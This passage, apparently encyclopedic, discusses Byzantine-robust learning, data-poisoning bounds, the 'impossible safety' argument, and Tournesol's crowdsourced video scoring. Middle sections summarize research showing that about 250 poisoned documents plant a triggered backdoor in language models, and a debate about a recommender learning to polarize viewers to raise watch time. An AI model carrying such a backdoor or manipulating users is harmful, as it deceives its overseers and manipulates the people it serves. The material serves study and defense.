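- A user who supplies enough honest data eventually gets the personal model they want, whatever data the others have supplied.

Under these conditions, if an attacker can steer the global model to a target with false gradients that converge, the attacker can also bring it as close to that target as they like with false data alone. The converse also holds. The result depends mainly on the second assumption, which guarantees that the system will learn what honest users show it. That guarantee also applies to someone who lies about their preferences, because the system can't exclude them from it.

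Earlier limits on defenses against false gradients therefore also apply to data poisoning. No method can guarantee a good result if half or more of the users are malicious. If *F* of *N* users are malicious, no method can guarantee an error smaller than *F*/(*N* − *F*) times the largest disagreement between honest users. With 10 malicious users out of 100, this limit is about 11% of the largest disagreement.

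In small experiments, one attacker faced ten honest users, each with 6,000 images of handwritten digits, and tried to make the global model misread every digit. The attack worked when the system penalized the *squared* distance between personal and global models, even in a version that used only 2,000 false data points against 60,000 honest ones. With a penalty on the plain distance, the gradient attack failed. The two penalties differ in the same way as the average and the median. An average minimizes the total squared distance to the reports, so distant reports pull harder than near ones, while a median minimizes the total distance, so every report pulls equally. Penalizing the plain distance is a simple and useful defense, although the failure of one attack doesn't rule out a better one.

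Deep neural networks fall outside the theorem. Swapping neurons can change a network's parameters without changing its behavior, so a user has no single preferred set of parameters for the system to recover. The result still covers a network's last layer if the rest is fixed. Given this limit, the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) goes too far in crediting the theorem with refuting the view that Byzantine attacks are less dangerous than they seem. El Mhamdi continued this line of research with Wassim Bouaziz and Nicolas Usunier in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024). In *Brief Announcement* (2024), Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues acknowledged that the practical importance of the Byzantine model remained unclear, but argued that its defenses are sometimes the best possible even against data poisoning alone.

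### The argument for "impossible safety"

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, applied these ideas to large language models and recommender systems. Hoang, Guerraoui and Rouault were among the eight authors, and Hoang signed as a member of Calicarpa and Tournesol. The argument, as it stood in the May 2023 revision, has five premises:

1. The most accurate models are very large and memorize much of their training data.
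2. They need more text than anyone has checked. The English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words and all books together about 10 trillion, but a billion people typing 300 words a day would produce about 1,000 trillion in a decade.
3. The people who write this text differ greatly. Even honest users would complete a sentence such as "vaccines are" in different ways.
4. Some contributors are fake or malicious. Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone.
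5. Training repeatedly averages contributions from users, so making it secure is unlikely to be easier than computing a secure average.

Two bounds limit how good a secure average can be. The robustness bound generalizes the example of the five ratings. If *f* of *N* users are malicious, and all the reports lie within a distance Δ of some center, no method can guarantee an error below Δ × *f*/(*N* − *f*).

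The other bound concerns differential privacy, a standard under which removing one person's data must barely change the probabilities of the possible results. For a model with *d* parameters, the worst-case average squared error is at least roughly proportional to *d*Δ²/*N*², ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for how strict the privacy is. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ² to grow in proportion to *d*, which makes the bound about *d*²/*N*². They conclude that accuracy requires far more users than parameters. A model with trillions of parameters would therefore need more users than there are people on Earth.

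They were also skeptical of the usual fixes, such as further training on better data or hidden instructions telling a chatbot how to behave, because these have no guarantees. They called for a moratorium on "premature and rushed deployment" and wanted regulators to presume that large models break the law until their developers show otherwise.

### From the bounds to "impossible"

In the paper's main example, one user in a thousand is malicious, the model has a trillion parameters, and no method can guarantee a squared error below a million. This is less alarming than it looks, because the error is then 1,000 units, while the same assumptions allow reports to be a million units from the center. Spread evenly, the error is 0.001 per parameter, on a scale where reports typically vary by about 1.

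The privacy bound shrinks in the same way. The error is about √*d*/*N* as a fraction of Δ, so by this formula a model with a trillion parameters needs many more than a million users. Large platforms have that many. The formula covers only one average and training takes a very large number of them, so private training is harder than this suggests. Still, the bound does not show that private training needs more users than there are people.

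Neither bound measures how a model behaves, and a tiny change to the parameters might make it dangerous in some situation even if a large one would be harmless. The bounds also apply to methods that must work for every possible set of reports and have no outside way to tell good reports from bad. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning can be secure if most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same source. They recommend verifying the identity of data providers, which would also weaken the fourth premise.

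Even a little trusted data can help a server resist a malicious majority. MBZUAI's *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026) describes Bant, a defense developed by the Abu Dhabi university and its partners. The server keeps a small trusted dataset and gives more weight to participants whose updates improve the model's results on it. In a test on heart recordings, with 60% of participants attacking with false labels, Bant scored 0.956 out of 1, while two other methods scored 0.014 and 0.262. This doesn't contradict the theorem about malicious majorities, which applies when the server has no trusted data.

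The 2022 paper makes a good case that nobody can promise both the highest accuracy and strong security when training on varied, unchecked data. The abstract makes a similar claim about "arbitrarily accurate and secure" models, but the title is stronger than the theorems support.

### Later evidence

Experiments have since given a more direct reason to worry about unchecked data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They wanted to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

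About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, they made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more of it. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing chatbots to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

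This result supports the concern in the 2022 paper but not its mathematics. With so small a fraction of bad data, the robustness bound would allow an almost perfect average, yet the backdoor worked. Souly and colleagues used ordinary training without special defenses, so they did not test whether a defense is possible. Further training on clean data gradually weakened another backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German, but they did not check whether backdoors planted early would survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior, and their largest model was far smaller than GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters.

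Research on defenses has also continued. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) analyzes MultiKrum, a version of Krum that combines several reports instead of choosing one. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), from Guerraoui's group, studies learning from participants whose data differ, and proves that a slightly modified Krum limits the error as long as fewer than half the participants are Byzantine.

The group also turned its research into software. *ByzFL* (2025) presents a free Python library for testing defenses against simulated attacks, because the field had no standard way to compare them. In EPFL's *Trustworthy AI without Trusted Data* (2025), Guerraoui says that trustworthy AI is possible without trusting any individual source of data. He assumes that most data are good, which helps reconcile this view with the paper he co-wrote on impossible safety. The software aims to limit the damage from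 bad data with rules such as the median. He also says that AI is still far from safe enough for critical uses such as medicine and transport.

EPFL lists Hoang, as "Hoang Le Nguyen", among 17 students and postdocs who worked with Guerraoui on the problem underlying ByzFL, but credits the software itself to six other people. He is now at Télécom Paris, where he studies how far malicious actors can poison recommender systems and AI agents.

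## Tournesol, Calicarpa and advisory work

Tournesol (French for "sunflower") is a free website where volunteers compare YouTube videos, and software turns their judgments into public recommendations. A few malicious participants can distort what such a system learns, and the EPFL group was studying by how much while Hoang was helping to build the site. In VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, Hoang traces Tournesol to five years of discussions with EPFL colleagues about the safety and ethics of large algorithms. He and a few friends spent about a year developing it in their spare time. In April 2021 they created the nonprofit Tournesol Association, of which Hoang is president.

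Volunteers wrote much of the code. EPFL contributed too, as did two technology companies, PolyConseil and Kleis, through their "Tech for Good" programs. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), the project's white paper, said the association was looking for money to hire developers.

The white paper's premise is that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". Hoang and his co-authors therefore wanted Tournesol to go beyond listing good videos and collect a large, secure database of human judgments that anyone could use to train recommender systems and, eventually, language models. The code is open, and anyone can download the ratings that contributors choose to make public. Private ratings still count toward the scores.

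### From a slider to a score

A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider between them. A position of 0 means the left video is far better, 50 means the two are equal, and 100 means the right video is far better. The 2021 version converted a position of 80 to (80 − 50)/50 = 0.6 in favor of the right-hand video.

By default, contributors judge which of two videos should be widely recommended. They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as "reliable and not misleading" and "entertaining and relaxing", and state how confident they are. Hoang and colleagues chose comparisons over star ratings because people use stars differently. If only very rigorous viewers rate a mathematics video, it could look less reliable than a sloppier video rated by easygoing viewers.

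The software then looks for personal scores, one for each contributor and video, and global scores, one for each video. It chooses the set with the lowest total penalty, which has three parts:

- A contributor's personal scores incur a penalty when they fit that person's comparisons badly.
- Each personal score incurs a penalty for its distance from the video's global score.
- Each global score incurs a penalty for its squared distance from zero.

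The first part uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method from the 1950s for turning comparisons into scores. In this model, if a contributor's score for one video is a point higher than for another, the contributor is about 2.7 times as likely to prefer the first as the second. The model is designed for a plain choice between two options, so it handled the slider poorly. A slider at 50 had no effect, although the contributor was reporting that the videos were about equally good. A slider at 80 pushed the scores apart less strongly than one at 100, but it kept pushing however wide the gap already was.

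The second part limits each person's influence. The penalty is the distance, not its square, so, as with a median, an extreme opinion pulls no harder than a mild one. Hoang and colleagues call this principle "one voter, one unit force". The pull also grows with the number of times the person has compared the video, reaching half its maximum after three comparisons and three quarters after nine.

The third part limits how far a few people can move a video's score. With the 2021 settings, the formula implies that a video compared by only one person could score at most half a point above or below zero, or an eighth of a point if that person had compared it only once. As more people rate a video, this limit weakens and the global score approaches the median of the personal scores.

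Hoang and colleagues hoped these rules would also make honesty the best strategy, which was the aim of Hoang's thesis. They acknowledged that their strategy-proofness theorem did not quite apply to Tournesol, partly because contributors compare videos instead of scoring them one by one.

Limiting each account's influence does little if one person can open many accounts. Tournesol's first defense against this was a list of trusted email domains, including those of EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders. Gmail was not on the list, because anyone can create many Gmail addresses. Contributors without a trusted address could rate videos and receive personal recommendations, but their ratings did not affect the global scores. Hoang and colleagues admitted that this shut out most potential contributors and still could not guarantee that every account was genuine. They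 were developing a system in which verified contributors could vouch for others.

### Putting contributors on a common scale

The white paper shows that two contributors can use the same slider very differently. "aidjango" mostly stayed near the middle, while "le_science4all", an account with the name of Hoang's channel, rated similar videos much more extremely. Much of the difference between their scores would therefore come from rating style rather than opinion.

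Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, addressed this problem, with Hoang as one of the four authors. "Sparse" means that each voter scores only a few of the options. In an example adapted from the paper, everyone agrees about four videos, but each half of the voters scores only three of them and uses its own scale:

| | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
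| Shared opinion | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Scores from group A | −3 | −2 | 0 | none |
| Scores from group B | none | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Averaging the available scores gives −3, −1, 2 and 6. This makes the gap between videos 3 and 4 larger than the gap between videos 2 and 3, when it should be half the size. Videos 2 and 3, which both groups scored, can be used to correct this. Group A puts them 2 points apart and group B puts them 4 apart, so group B's scale is twice as wide. Halving group B's scores and then subtracting 2 gives −2, 0 and 1, which match group A's scores for videos 2 and 3. The combined scores are −3, −2, 0 and 1, with every gap correct.

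Allouah and colleagues prove that rescaling each voter's scores separately cannot reliably recover a shared opinion. Their algorithm, Mehestan, can do so under three conditions. All voters must agree once differences of scale are removed, every two voters must have scored at least two of the same videos and scored them differently, and each video must have enough voters. Real contributors disagree, and on a site with thousands of videos, two contributors may have scored none in common. The theorem therefore shows that the method works in an ideal case, but does not guarantee accurate scores on Tournesol. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method can both recover an opinion shared by only a majority and limit each voter's influence in the way they require.

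That limit is the paper's other main result. A voting rule is "Lipschitz resilient" if removing any one voter changes no score by more than a fixed amount *L*. Neither the average nor the median passes this test. If a malicious voter is the only person to score a video, both simply return that voter's score. Allouah and colleagues add a pull toward zero to the median, choosing the score *z* that minimizes

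*z*²/(2*L*) + the sum of the distances between *z* and each voter's score.

Suppose *L* is 0.1. A lone voter who gives a video 100 can raise its score only to 0.1. If honest voters all give it 2, each raises its score by 0.1, and it reaches 2 after 20 votes. The drawback of this security is that an excellent video stays near zero until enough people have voted on it.

Tournesol's later scoring software, Solidago, combines these ideas in four steps. It first assigns voting rights, using trusted email domains and a method that spreads trust from one contributor to another. Next, it turns each person's comparisons into scores, then puts everyone's scores on a common scale with a version of Mehestan. Finally, it combines these scores into global scores that are easy to read.

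The second step uses a generalized Bradley–Terry model, which fixes the problem with the slider. In one version, a rating of 0.6 fits best when the two videos' scores are about 2.4 points apart, and a rating of 0 when they are equal. Contributors can now report that one video is somewhat better without pushing the scores ever further apart.

### How many people use it

Tournesol's browser extension displays its recommendations on YouTube, even to people without an account. The extension had 1,676 Firefox users around August 2025, 1,916 in October 2025 and 1,707 in the first half of 2026, according to its page in Mozilla's add-on store. All three figures are below the 2,647 that Firefox Stats' *Tournesol Extension* lists for a version released in September 2023. The extension has more users on Chrome, over 4,000 according to Chromeboard's *Tournesol Extension*, which also lists an update from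 February 2026.

That is about 6,000 people in total, or about three for every million YouTube users. It is also hard to tell from the number of installations whether the recommendations change what people watch, let alone what they learn or believe.

Ratings are also thinly spread. A volunteer who runs the forum community *Tournesol (English)* had made about 500 comparisons of some 200 videos since January 2023, and nobody else had compared around half of those videos. Under the rules described above, such videos cannot score far from zero. A popular video that the volunteer shared ranked 209th on the site's all-time list, with a score of 37 and 136 comparisons from 47 contributors, so a few dozen people can decide the result even near the top. Hoang told VentureBeat that the lack of data was by far Tournesol's main limitation.

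### Whose judgment is it?

A small group of volunteers may want different things than the public does. People with a cause to promote have more reason to sign up, and many others will never hear of the site. Hoang and colleagues predicted in 2021 that young, technically minded men would be overrepresented. They also found that a few contributors supplied most of the ratings.

Limiting each person's influence prevents the most active contributors from dominating, but it doesn't make up for the absence of people who don't contribute. Hoang and colleagues therefore asked contributors for demographic details and considered giving more weight to members of underrepresented groups. They also considered giving experts more weight in their own fields, for example on the reliability of videos about vaccines. Both ideas were plans for research, and they could conflict because experts are not representative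 of the public.

Giving some voters extra weight can correct imbalances only in traits Tournesol records, such as age or gender, and not the fact that everyone on the site cares enough about recommendations to spend time comparing videos. If only ten older women take part, giving them more weight also makes the result depend heavily on those ten. The trusted email domains may have tilted the first group of voters further toward universities and other institutions.

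Tournesol contributors cannot see how others voted while they are comparing two videos. This guards against a common problem with online voting on sites such as Reddit, where an early upvote on a comment can attract more because people follow the crowd.

Hoang accepts that crowdsourcing has biases but argues that it is still better than YouTube's system, which prioritizes keeping people watching over most other aims. That is a reasonable defense of Tournesol as an optional source of recommendations. But Hoang would eventually like large platforms to adopt the scores for everyone. If YouTube did so, the defense would be much weaker, because a few thousand volunteers would be choosing for billions of people who had never voted.

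### YouTube as an alignment problem

Hoang's main reason for starting with YouTube is its influence. He argues, as in *Le fabuleux chantier*, that a recommender with the wrong goal can do harm on a huge scale without being especially intelligent.

In 2021, Hoang thought it quite likely that YouTube's algorithm would reach artificial general intelligence (a broad, humanlike range of abilities) within about ten years. Members of LessWrong debated this soon after Tournesol opened to contributors. The person who started the discussion had at first dismissed the idea, but had become less sure after talking to Hoang.

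The argument was that a system trained to maximize viewing time might learn to change its viewers, for example by recommending polarizing political videos because polarized people go on to watch more of them. One commenter replied that training a model to predict past behavior would not reward this, because the model cannot affect the data on which its developers score it. The answer was that the danger comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Researchers had already tried such a method on YouTube, though outsiders could not tell whether the company relied on it.

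Another commenter doubted that YouTube could afford such a large model. Running GPT-3 cost about 6 cents per 1,000 tokens (word fragments), while a video maker earned 1 to 3 cents per ad view. The commenter estimated that a model 100 times larger would have to bring in about 30 times as much revenue, but then became less certain because GPT-3 was about 100 times larger than its predecessor and much better.

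Others asked how dangerous a system could be if it could only recommend existing videos. Hoang thought YouTube has so many videos that one will be close to whatever the system would ideally show. That is plausible for persuading people, but less so for tasks that require something new, such as designing a better AI.

The hardest objection to answer was that YouTube was not trying to build general intelligence, while other wealthy companies were and would probably succeed first. The person who had opened the discussion agreed. The objection weakens the ten-year forecast but not the argument from influence. Tournesol's data could be useful to alignment researchers in any case, because they contain the honest mistakes, disagreements and possible attacks that a method for learning human values would have to handle.

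### When a vote in favor lowers the score

In June 2025, Hoang and other researchers linked to Tournesol published two papers on monotonicity, the property that judging one option better than another never lowers the preferred option's score. If a system lacks this property, people may have a reason to hide their preferences or lie about them.

The first, *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025), examines methods for training chatbots. One is direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model using pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Bareilles and colleagues applied it to six versions of Meta's Llama model with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. After a training step, the score of the preferred answer sometimes fell, and the score of the rejected answer sometimes rose. Other researchers had already seen the probability of preferred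 answers fall in this way.

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even in a very simple model. Suppose a program scores videos only by how much mathematics they contain. Video A has one unit of mathematics and video B has two, so if each unit is worth *β* points, A scores *β* and B scores 2*β*. If a contributor prefers A, the program can put A ahead only by making *β* negative. If *β* goes from 1 to −1, A's score falls from 1 to −1 and B's from 2 to −2. A now ranks above B, but it has dropped below every video with no mathematics, since those score zero.

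In this example, the preferred video still gained on its rival. Bareilles and colleagues prove that this weaker property, which they call local pairwise monotonicity, holds for a wide class of methods that includes DPO. If training has settled at a minimum of the total error and someone adds a comparison with a very small weight *ε*, the gap between the two options changes by approximately

*ε* × *k* × *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*.

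The positive number *k* measures how strongly the comparison still pushes for a wider gap. The vector *g* describes how the gap changes with each of the model's parameters, and the matrix *H* describes the curvature of the error around the minimum. If the error curves upward in every direction and the parameters affect the gap at all, the expression is positive.

These conditions are hard for a language model to meet, since developers may stop training before it reaches such a minimum. Bareilles and colleagues also prove a version for a single small training step on one comparison, which doesn't require a minimum. Under either result, both answers can still fall relative to a third. The researchers give a sufficient condition for the preferred answer's own score to rise, but it involves a matrix with a row for every possible answer, and they consider it highly unlikely that any language model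 meets the condition.

Earlier work had proved that the generalized Bradley–Terry model is fully monotone, but the model gives a score of zero to every video that nobody has compared. Fageot and colleagues prove that certain kinds of information about a video, such as its channel, can be used to estimate its score without losing monotonicity. When the channel is used, the video's score is the channel's score plus a correction for the individual video. This would let Tournesol give a new video from a respected channel a good score before anyone has rated it.

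In simulations with 20 options in 10 groups, this method needed far fewer comparisons than the older model to reach the same accuracy. The test favored the method, because Fageot and colleagues generated the data with a model of the same form, in which options in a group tended to have similar scores. On YouTube, the benefit would depend on how similar the scores of each channel's videos are. Starting scores based on channels would also help established creators more than newcomers, who have no record.

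### Calicarpa and the Orange council

Hoang founded the software security company Calicarpa in 2023 with Sébastien Rouault. Hoang became chief executive, and Rouault took charge of the technical side. The company has also been a base for Hoang's research. Allouah and colleagues list his affiliations as Calicarpa and Tournesol, but not EPFL. Both founders still gave Calicarpa as their affiliation in the June 2025 paper by Bareilles and colleagues.

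Since 2021, Hoang has also sat on the Data and AI Ethics Council of Orange, the French telecommunications company. The council is advisory, so Orange decides whether to follow its recommendations.
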